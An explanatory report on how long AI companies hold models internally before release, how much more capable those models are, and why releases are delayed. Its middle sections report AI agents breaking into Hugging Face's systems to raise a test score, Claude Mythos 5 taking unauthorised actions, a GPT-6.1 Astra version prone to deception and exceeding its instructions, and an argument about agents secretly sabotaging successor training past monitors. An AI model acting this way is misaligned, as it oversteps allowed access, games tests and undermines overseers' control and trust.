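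The length of a test is an even poorer guide than its starting date to how long a company has had a model. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 for longer than the three working days of testing, since Apollo had received a checkpoint 12 days before launch. Some testing also continues after release. Red teamers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, although the public had been using it since mid-May. And a company that gives testers less time than before may still be keeping its models just as long before release.

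METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 than the one released, as ARC had with GPT-4. Such access shows that some version of the model existed, but not that staff were regularly using one as capable as the final product. In principle, a company could also send a model to testers before letting its own staff use it. The lower bound is therefore very likely to hold, but not certain.

### Did competition shorten the gap?

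In a post for Redwood Research, Buck argues that the delay before public release has become shorter. He gives GPT-4 and o1 as examples of OpenAI keeping an important advance to itself for months, but thinks that companies now tend to release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them, mainly because of pressure from competitors. OpenAI's lead has shrunk since ChatGPT came out, and he doubts that it could hold back a leading model for seven months again.

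Leading models now typically keep first place for only about seven weeks, so a company that held back its best model for seven months would probably release something that several competitors had already beaten. Companies therefore have a strong reason to release models quickly, at least when a model's main value is as a product.

The dates are also broadly consistent with his claim. No entry after o1 in the table shows a seven-month gap, and Fable 5.1 can't have had one. But most of the later entries are lower bounds, and the 12 days listed for Opus 4.6 don't rule out a gap of four months. Frequent releases don't rule out long gaps either, because a company with three models in preparation at once could publish one every two months and still hold each for six.

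Gaps took some time to shorten after o1. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, so it had a working model about four months before the public could use it.

Mythos Preview is a harder case for Buck because Anthropic withheld it from the public altogether, despite having several strong competitors in early 2026. In a footnote, Buck points out that Anthropic published the model's test results about a month after staff began using it, though the system card's dates make it six weeks. This reasonably answers his question of how much more company employees know than outsiders, but published test results do little for someone who wants to use the model. Buck estimates that working at an AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and employees he asked gave a similar figure. That estimate covers safety methods and research secrets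 as well as models, so it doesn't measure the release gap.

The gap also depends on the kind of model. GPT-4 was a major advance in the scale of training, and o1 was a major advance in training method. Many later releases, such as Opus 4.7, were small updates, which probably need less preparation. The typical gap could therefore shrink because companies now release more small updates, even if they hold major new models as long as before. Companies also have more practice at post-training and safety testing than OpenAI had in 2022, which should save time whether or not they face competition.

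The delay before public release still seems to have shortened when only the larger advances are compared, though less dramatically. GPT-4 was released about seven months after its training ended. Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the release of a comparable public model, Fable 5. The real difference may be somewhat larger, because the 15 weeks are counted from when staff received an early version. On the other hand, Fable 5's safeguards kept some of the most important abilities from the public.

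Informal estimates put the current gap at two to six weeks for an update and one to three months for a newly pretrained model. These are guesses with no systematic record behind them, though they are compatible with the few dates available. Outside testers had GPT-5.5 three weeks before release and GPT-5 four weeks before, and the gap for Fable 5.1 was at most three months. But the ranges are wide enough that many other dates would fit too, and the available dates are not enough to show whether two weeks or six is more typical.

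Release gaps have probably become shorter since GPT-4, and competition is one likely cause. The evidence doesn't show how much of the change is due to competition rather than smaller updates and better preparation. Buck thinks the trend could reverse. If one company gained a secure lead because its models were speeding up its own research, it would have less reason to release them. Mythos Preview is not a clear example of this, because Anthropic's main stated reason for restricting it was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

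### Public in which country?

Some models become public in the United States before they do elsewhere. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the European Union later than the United States or not at all. The figure for the United Kingdom was 7%.

The clearest example is Claude 3 Opus. It was the highest-scoring model on the ECI, but people in the EU could not use it through Anthropic's website until 71 days after Americans could. That is longer than the 42 days between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its limited release. European developers, however, could connect their own programs to Claude 3 Opus on the same day as American developers. People in the UK never had to wait for a model that led the index.

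Meta's models were the most likely to be late or missing. About 26% of its releases were late or missing in the EU, and about 15% in the UK. Across all four companies, the study found 68 such cases, counting the EU and the UK separately. It tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation, particularly data protection rules and how they apply to training on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text-only models. Nine cases had other main causes, including shortages of computing power and poor support for local languages.

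GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, and the EU could not yet enforce them.

Delays became less common over time, and the study found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. For those models, measuring the gap up to the American release date makes little difference in Europe, but in earlier years it could understate the wait there by more than two months. Public access can also end. GovAI notes that American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable, which was already widely available, and the restricted version of Mythos.

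### Models that never come out

The table has a selection problem because almost all the models in it were eventually released. The exception is Mythos Preview, which is included only because Anthropic published a system card for it even though the public couldn't use it. A model that is never released has no release date, so an average of release gaps leaves it out.

Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it routinely trains and tests many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, including Model 2, which its staff use heavily. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes another, Model 1, which is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 and which Anthropic doesn't expect to use widely even internally. An unreleased model may therefore be a discarded experiment rather than a product the company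 is holding back, and adding every unreleased model to the table would mix the two cases.

The problem also affects comparisons between years. Suppose a company starts using two models internally on 1 August 2026, then releases one after six weeks and the other after eight months. In early December, an outsider sees only the first and records a gap of six weeks, because the second will not come out until April 2027. Models from 2022 and 2023 have had plenty of time to come out, while the 2026 entries can include only those released quickly. Release gaps would therefore seem to have shrunk even if companies were holding models as long as before.

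This bias can't explain the short gaps of particular models such as Fable 5.1, but it makes any recent average too low. To correct it, outsiders would need to know about models while companies were still using them privately. METR took a step toward this in February 2026, when it began a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models at the time, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If such a study were repeated regularly and recorded when staff first used each model, it would count models that are still waiting for release and those that are never released.

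## How much more capable are the unreleased models?

In July 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was about a month ahead of its best public one on a broad index of ability, and probably further ahead on the company's own research problems. Other models were roughly three to six months ahead shortly before they, or equivalent models, became public. In November, people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described a much larger gap, but they gave no scores.

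### Model 2

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. It describes Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks. Staff use both models heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is exploratory and that it doesn't intend to release it.

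Anthropic gives results for Model 2 and two earlier models on two tests.

| Model | AECI | CoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.91 | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 162.79 | 62.8% |

The best public Claude model on 15 July was Fable 5. Safeguards limited Fable 5 in cybersecurity, but in other areas the score of its counterpart, Mythos 5, is a fair guide to the capability available to the public.

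AECI is Anthropic's version of the ECI. It includes internal benchmarks as well as external ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Model 2 leads Mythos 5 by 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. The scores' two decimal places suggest more precision than such an index can offer. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 is more than six points wide, and if Anthropic's scores are about as uncertain, a 1.5-point lead could easily be noise.

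CoBench is a narrower test in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that came up in Anthropic's own work and that its staff have already solved. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff entirely would score about 85%. Model 2 scored well below that, but it beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points.

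Converting that lead into months requires a normal rate of progress on CoBench, which these results don't provide because Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview but scored lower. The slopes of two benchmarks in Epoch AI's index allow a rough estimate instead. If CoBench's slope were as shallow as WeirdML's, a rise from 50.3% to 62.8% would correspond to about 6.5 index points, or five months at the pace of 2025. If it were as steep as ARC-AGI's, the rise would correspond to 2.4 points, or a little under two months. Both estimates are longer than the lead AECI gives.

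Much of the disagreement comes from Mythos 5's poor result on CoBench. If Model 2 is compared with Mythos Preview instead, it is 3.9 points ahead on AECI, and its CoBench gain corresponds to 1.6 to 4.2 points using the same borrowed slopes, so the two tests are compatible. But this comparison probably favors the later models, because removing the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably lowered its score on the rest.

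Model 2 may also be unusually good at Anthropic's kind of work. Mowshowitz guesses that the company didn't give it the full set of general skills, because it was meant for internal use, and that AECI therefore understates its lead. This would explain why it stands out on research problems but scores only slightly higher on the general index. The small gain on the index may also be because many tests have become too easy. Anthropic says it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If the benchmarks behind AECI have the same problem, a better model would gain few points on them.

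Mowshowitz goes further and presumes that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes. He bases this on Anthropic's remark that Model 2 is not as big an improvement as Mythos Preview was over Opus 4.6. But that remark only rules out a very large lead and is equally consistent with a small one.

Judging by general scores, the public soon had a comparable model. In Epoch AI's September results, GPT-6 Astra was about three points above Fable 5, twice Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 50 days after the date Anthropic's report covers. Model 2 may still have been better at Anthropic's research, but no public model has a published CoBench score to compare.

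### Converting scores into months, and months into ability

The conversion from an index score to a lead in time is a division:

months ahead = difference in score / points of progress per month

The answer depends heavily on the rate of progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on LessWrong, reports several rates that Anthropic calculated in April 2026 by splitting its trend at different models. AECI rose by 15.5 points a year before Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 points a year from Opus 4.5 onwards. If the trend is split at Opus 4.6 instead, the later rate is 67.4 points a year, but that figure mostly reflects the single jump to Mythos Preview.

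| Points per year | Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 (1.5 points) | Model 2's lead over Mythos Preview (3.9 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 35 days | 91 days |
| 28.8 | 19 days | 49 days |
| 67.4 | 8 days | 21 days |

Mowshowitz's "about a month" therefore fits the slowest of these rates. When progress is faster, the same difference in score represents less time.

For time horizons, the calculation usually runs the other way, from a lead in time to a difference in ability. If the horizon doubles every D months, a lead of L months contains L/D doublings, so

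ratio of time horizons = 2^(L/D)

A lead of a given length is worth more when progress is faster:

| Doubling time (D) | One-month lead | Three-month lead | A 10-hour horizon after a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.10 times | 1.35 times | 13.5 hours |
| 4 months | 1.19 times | 1.68 times | 16.8 hours |
| 2 months | 1.41 times | 2.83 times | 28.3 hours |

METR's doubling time is about seven months for the whole period since 2019 and about four months for models released since 2023. If the more recent pace doubled again, the doubling time would be about two months.

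Both formulas treat progress as smooth, although companies improve their models in steps. They also use one rate for the whole period, and there is good reason to think the rate has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Multiplying the older AECI rate of 15.5 points a year by that range would put Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 at between 12 and 27 days.

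METR had extensive access to private data, but outsiders can't check most of its reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of research speed due to AI as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible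 that the July models had already crossed that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has now crossed it.

### Was Model 2's small lead typical?

Two other cases allow a similar calculation, and both leads were larger. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, its best public model was Opus 4.6. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that they scored about 161 and 153, a difference of eight points. Just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its best public model was GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI scored them at 166 and 162 in September.

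| Unreleased model and date | Best public model from the same company | Difference | Lead at the 2025 rate | Lead at twice that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | About 8 points (AECI) | 6 months | 3 months |
| Model 2, July 2026 | Fable 5, scored as Mythos 5 | 1.5 points (AECI) | 1.2 months | 0.6 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, early September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 points (ECI) | 3.4 months | 1.7 months |

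The first two rows use 15.5 points a year as the 2025 rate, and the third uses Epoch AI's 14. Each lead compares a company's internal model only with its own public models. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, which scored 164, two days before Astra's launch, so OpenAI's internal model was only two points ahead of the best public model from any company.

The figure for Mythos Preview is the least certain. Anthropic's August report gives it 158.91, about two points below the April reading, perhaps because the company recalculated its index or because the graph was hard to read precisely. *Over eight months of progress in two* warns that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their AECI scores. The post also cites, without verifying it, an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who tried to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale and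 got a less impressive result.

Time horizons can't show how much more capable the unreleased models are. If horizons double every 131 days and Mythos Preview is six months ahead of Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 12 hours, then Mythos Preview's would be about 32 hours. But METR could only estimate it as "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR has the same trouble measuring newer public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

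A model's lead also differs between subjects. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. The best public model may be above or below the trend, so Mythos Preview's lead over it may be shorter or longer than seven months. Still, the result shows that a company can have a large advantage in one field that a general score would only partly reflect.

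These three cases suggest that the capability gap widens and narrows within months. It is widest when a company has finished a major new model but not yet released it, as Anthropic had in April, and it shrinks on the day of release. Model 2's small lead over Fable 5, which had come out only five weeks earlier, fits this pattern.

### What OpenAI gained from using Astra early

A lead of a few months can still be valuable. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote on 5 September that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said productivity had risen so much that OpenAI moved some of its plans forward by six months and would launch those products at DevDay, its September developer conference, instead of in mid-2027. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the post and describes the leading companies as living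 in the future for a while.

Sottiaux's six-month figure is a change in the schedule for certain products, not a measurement of Astra's lead, and September to mid-2027 is closer to nine months. He was also promoting a model his company had launched two days earlier. Still, he was well placed to know whether his team's plans had changed, and a model with a lead of about three months could plausibly save more than that on a particular project if it made a difficult step possible.

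OpenAI has published figures on its internal use of AI, which Liberty also reports. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices that outside developers pay. Researchers who ran experiments were each running more than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Liberty points out that the 3.1 ratio doesn't mean research was moving 3.1 times as fast, because other parts of the work can become the bottleneck. The figures also cover all the AI that researchers used, so they don't show how much Astra added beyond the models already on sale.

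OpenAI's work on its own computer chip, Jalapeño, provides a more specific result. Codex, running on Astra, wrote programs for some of the calculations that the chip performs in language models. On selected parts of those models, its programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as existing ones written by human experts. That speedup is useful to a company that runs such calculations constantly, but it compares Astra with people. Measuring the benefit of early access would have required giving the same task to GPT-5.6 Sol.

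Liberty raises the question of whether a developer's private lead grows faster than competitors can catch up. If an unreleased model helps its developer build the next one before competitors have caught up with the first, the gap can reappear after every release. Astra's case doesn't settle this, because the timing may not have allowed Astra to help build its successor.

### Evidence from November

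The strongest claims about unreleased models come from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 24 November. It draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Some of them doubt that the newest models can be released safely. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were already public by then, so the comparison is presumably with them.

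More than two dozen sources are much better evidence than one rumour, and people inside a company can see models that no outsider has tested. In the replies Mills quotes, OpenAI and Anthropic discuss safety and the pace of releases but do not dispute that their internal models are stronger. Both companies' internal models were therefore probably substantially ahead of their public ones in November.

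The article does not tie the phrase "far more powerful" to a named model or a test, so it does not establish how large the lead is. Sources who are worried about a model may remember its most alarming successes better than its ordinary failures. They may also be describing a model that is exceptional at mathematics and hacking but only slightly better at office work. Mills herself writes that the internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

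The phrase could describe a lead of only a few months. At twice the 2025 rate, three months of progress would add nearly eight points to AECI, about the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Many people who used both would call Mythos Preview far more powerful. The July figures don't contradict the article, since Model 2 was one exploratory model and the companies had four more months to train others.

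More concrete evidence came in November 2026, when an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased research version of Claude. Mathematicians had tried for more than 150 years to prove the hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Unlike a benchmark, an unsolved problem can test abilities beyond what people can already do. The proof shows that Anthropic had an internal system that could, with a mathematician's involvement, do something no person had managed.

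A single success does not show how much better the unreleased system was than the public ones. To find out, someone would have to give Fable 5.2 the same problem, with the same computing power, tools and expert help. It also doesn't show how often the model fails on problems of similar difficulty. Mathematics is a poor sample of general ability, because the newer training methods work best in subjects where answers can be checked. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis could still be no better than its public counterpart at planning a project from a vague request.

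OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. On 8 September, the company published a solution by an unreleased model that it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". There is a dispute over how OpenAI reached the solution and who deserves credit. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once, so the result reflects an enormous amount of computing as well as a better model. Still, OpenAI was already using a stronger model five days after it began releasing Astra.

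## Why do companies hold back a working model?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly gave safety reasons for holding back new models. They said that outsiders might misuse a model, or that it had deceived people or exceeded its instructions in tests. Unfinished training, scarce computing power, government intervention and fear of copying can also keep a working model from the public, but some of these are harder to document.

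### Delays to training, internal use and release

A company can delay a model's training, its use by staff, or its public release. Anthropic had done all three by 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers and users intend) and protect its weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes a passage about two other delays. Anthropic limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that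 detect and block dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models.

If a company delays pretraining, the next model arrives later for everyone, including staff. Delaying internal use can shorten the release gap, which starts when staff begin using the model regularly. Delaying public release leaves employees with a model that customers don't have, and the capability gap widens if the company keeps improving its internal models in the meantime.

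CyberScoop reported a six-week pause on releasing Anthropic's latest model, but the paragraph reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) describes a six-week pause on pretraining the next one. Amodei gave no end date for the release pause. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, so the release pause probably began after that.

These were the main delays that the two companies disclosed in 2026:

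| When | Company | Stage | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Mythos Preview | Never released | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Summer | OpenAI | Some frontier training, including for GPT-6 Astra | Two weeks, longer for some runs | A break-in at Hugging Face by its AI agents |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 |
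| September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Until it had more safeguards | Agents that exceeded their instructions |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No October launch as planned | Poor results in alignment tests |
| By November | Anthropic | Full internal use of one frontier model | Not stated | Further testing and stronger monitoring |
| By November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its classifiers improve | Risk of misuse |
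| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |

Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones those capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days in the group's model, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

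Both could be right. Six weeks is nearly as long as a leading model usually keeps first place, so Anthropic could lose its position because of the delay. But the company's researchers keep working in the meantime, and the training run can use whatever they learn before it starts.

The estimate covers only the pretraining delay. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and is moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Many of them came from the teams that build its models, so their absence may slow the company more than the delay does.

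A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a generation of models and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing Anthropic's original schedule.

### Unfinished training and safeguards

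A model can be useful to its developer well before it is ready for customers. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and revision before releasing GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra also needed extra time.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They did so on their own initiative to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI then stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. Its *Path to Astra* says the company used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. OpenAI held back some larger reinforcement learning runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer and restarted one on 28 August. Astra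 also needed stronger protection against misuse by hackers before its release in September. In a statement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the safety and alignment work "took us some extra time", but did not say how much.

Anthropic's pause that summer also followed incidents involving its agents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Product teams stopped developing new features. A pause like this can also delay models that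 have already finished training, because the people who would prepare them for customers are doing other work.

Some of the work remaining before release has little to do with danger. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, points out that a public model needs a user interface, arrangements with cloud companies, and legal and publicity work. It also needs training in tasks such as designing PowerPoint slides, which a model used only for AI research doesn't need.

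### The cost and shortage of computing power

Chips that are serving customers are unavailable for research, and a larger model needs more chips for each answer. Anthropic charged its partners five times as much for Mythos Preview as for its Opus models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, suggests that the price could reflect a model with about five times as many active parameters, the numbers it uses to produce each piece of text. This is a guess, since Anthropic has not published the model's size. The high price also doesn't prove that Anthropic had too few chips for a general release, and the company gave a different reason for restricting the model.

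The clearest documented cases are regional. GovAI studied American models that reached Europe late or not at all, and found that companies held some of them back mainly because of a shortage of computing power.

Anthropic already uses much of its computing power itself. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for roughly a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. The fund estimates that more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and this internal use. These are an investor's figures, not Anthropic's, but if they are roughly right, releasing a very large model to everyone would compete with a lot of research for computing power.

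### Misuse

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known model that a company withheld because of what users might do with it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model broadly and published a 244-page system card for it. Selected technology companies got access through Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme. *The Deferral Trap*, a publication on AI governance, describes the aim as letting defenders get ahead before less responsible organisations had models with similar hacking abilities.

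Anthropic's staff were using the model by then, so the company considered it safe enough for employees but not for the public. When Fable 5 came out in June, its safeguards still prevented customers from using most of the cybersecurity ability.

OpenAI and Google also hold back part of what their models can do. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but the public version refuses to write code that demonstrates an attack. Google offers Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which has fewer restrictions on security work, only to defenders it has vetted. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* concludes that what businesses can buy off the shelf is "by design, a step behind" what the companies know their models can do.

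Using classifiers to block dangerous requests lets a company sell a strong model without giving customers access to its most dangerous skill, as long as the classifiers can recognise those requests. In November Anthropic decided that its classifiers were not good enough to do this for more capable models. It therefore stopped releasing new frontier models altogether, even to the many users who would only have made harmless requests.

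Patel objects that a model too dangerous for the public is far too dangerous to help build its successor. If a company's monitoring can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he argues, it can't be trusted to catch a group of AI agents secretly sabotaging the next model's training. The objection is weaker when the danger comes from users, since a determined criminal may try thousands of wordings until one gets past the classifier, while employees are known to the company and have little reason to try. It is much stronger when the model itself can't be trusted, because the same fault then affects employees too.

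### Failed alignment tests

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it announced that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, writes that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do to complete a task.

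The model's fault was closely related to its improvement. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), Jain said that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle finishes more tasks, but it may also try to get around rules that block it.

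A misuse classifier is little help here, because the user's request may be harmless. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy a database, and the agent might then open an application it has no permission to use. The company can restrict what the agent can access, or it can retrain the model. OpenAI released the next model in the line, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers had to wait only a little longer for a successor.

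Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but thinks OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. A company that can cancel a release can also go ahead with it, and will usually have a financial reason to.

### Government review

In June 2026 an American executive order set up a process for the government to review AI models before release. Federal agencies were to develop a classified set of tests for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), the developer of such a model could then give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The review can therefore delay a limited release as well as a general one, but it may add less than a month because the company can continue its own tests at the same time.

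The order made this voluntary, but the government soon used stronger powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an October 2026 article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

Fable 5 had been public for three days when general access to it was interrupted. For the next 19 days, the best Claude model available to everyone was Opus 4.8, which scored about five points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gap is roughly four months of progress at the pace since late 2024. A table of release dates would not show the interruption, because Fable 5's release date did not change.

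OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare article describes the overall result as a licensing system in practice. Unlike an alignment test, such a system can hold back a model its developer considers ready.

### Fear of copying

A rival can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The rival needs only enough access to collect answers, not the stronger model's weights. A company can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, but keeping the model private prevents it more reliably.

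One researcher quoted in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expects companies to train a large model, keep it to themselves because releasing it "risks distillation", and use it to train cheaper models for customers.

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes how rivals also copy research methods. After a company deploys a model based on a new advance, other companies work out what it did and reproduce it. Holding the model back could delay this.

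Copying is nevertheless the least well documented of these motives. The researcher was describing what companies would do, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI attributed any of the delays in the table to copying. A company may have more than one motive and prefer to talk about safety, so its silence about copying isn't strong evidence either way.

### Revenue, rivals and open-weight models

Holding back a finished model is expensive. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy quoted by Willison (2026), argues that companies earn back the cost of training mainly in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period. Ball was writing in June, when the American government was limiting access to new models, and he added that nobody builds data centres costing $100 billion to serve about a hundred approved companies.

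Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's training delay, as the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and there were rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a major breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

A company loses even more by waiting when it has close rivals. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. Several companies might prefer a slower pace, but any that slows down alone risks losing customers to the others.

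Open-weight models add to the pressure. Anyone can download these and run them on their own computers, so customers don't have to wait for Anthropic or OpenAI. There are several estimates of how far behind they are:

- Epoch AI puts the average lag at three months, or about 7 points on its index. Its list of models runs only to October 2025. At 14 points a year, a 7-point gap would take six months to close, so three months may be too short.
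- Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* finds an average of just under five months across 18 benchmarks, with almost no change over time. In coding the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks it grew moderately. Doubleword is a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject.
- Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but he was comparing countries, so this is only a rough guide.

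SemiAnalysis argues that a single trend hides how the lag behind leading companies changes. It widens when one of them finds a new method, as happened with reasoning models, and narrows as others copy the method. A company that withholds a model can therefore expect a similar one to be freely available within about a year, and often sooner.

### What researchers expected in 2025

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at leading AI companies and four who used to. They asked whether companies would release models that could contribute meaningfully to AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend, for instance on the company's culture or on what governments did.

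The most common reason interviewees gave for expecting secrecy, in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Limited computing power came up in 10 interviews. One researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case the company would gain more from using the model than from renting it out. Security or the spread of capabilities, including distillation, came up in 6 interviews.

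On the other side, people in ten interviews mentioned the need for revenue and investment. A start-up founder said that researchers think about superintelligence, while their employers have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors that sales are growing. In seven interviews, people mentioned government intervention, which some thought would prevent a company from keeping such a model to itself.

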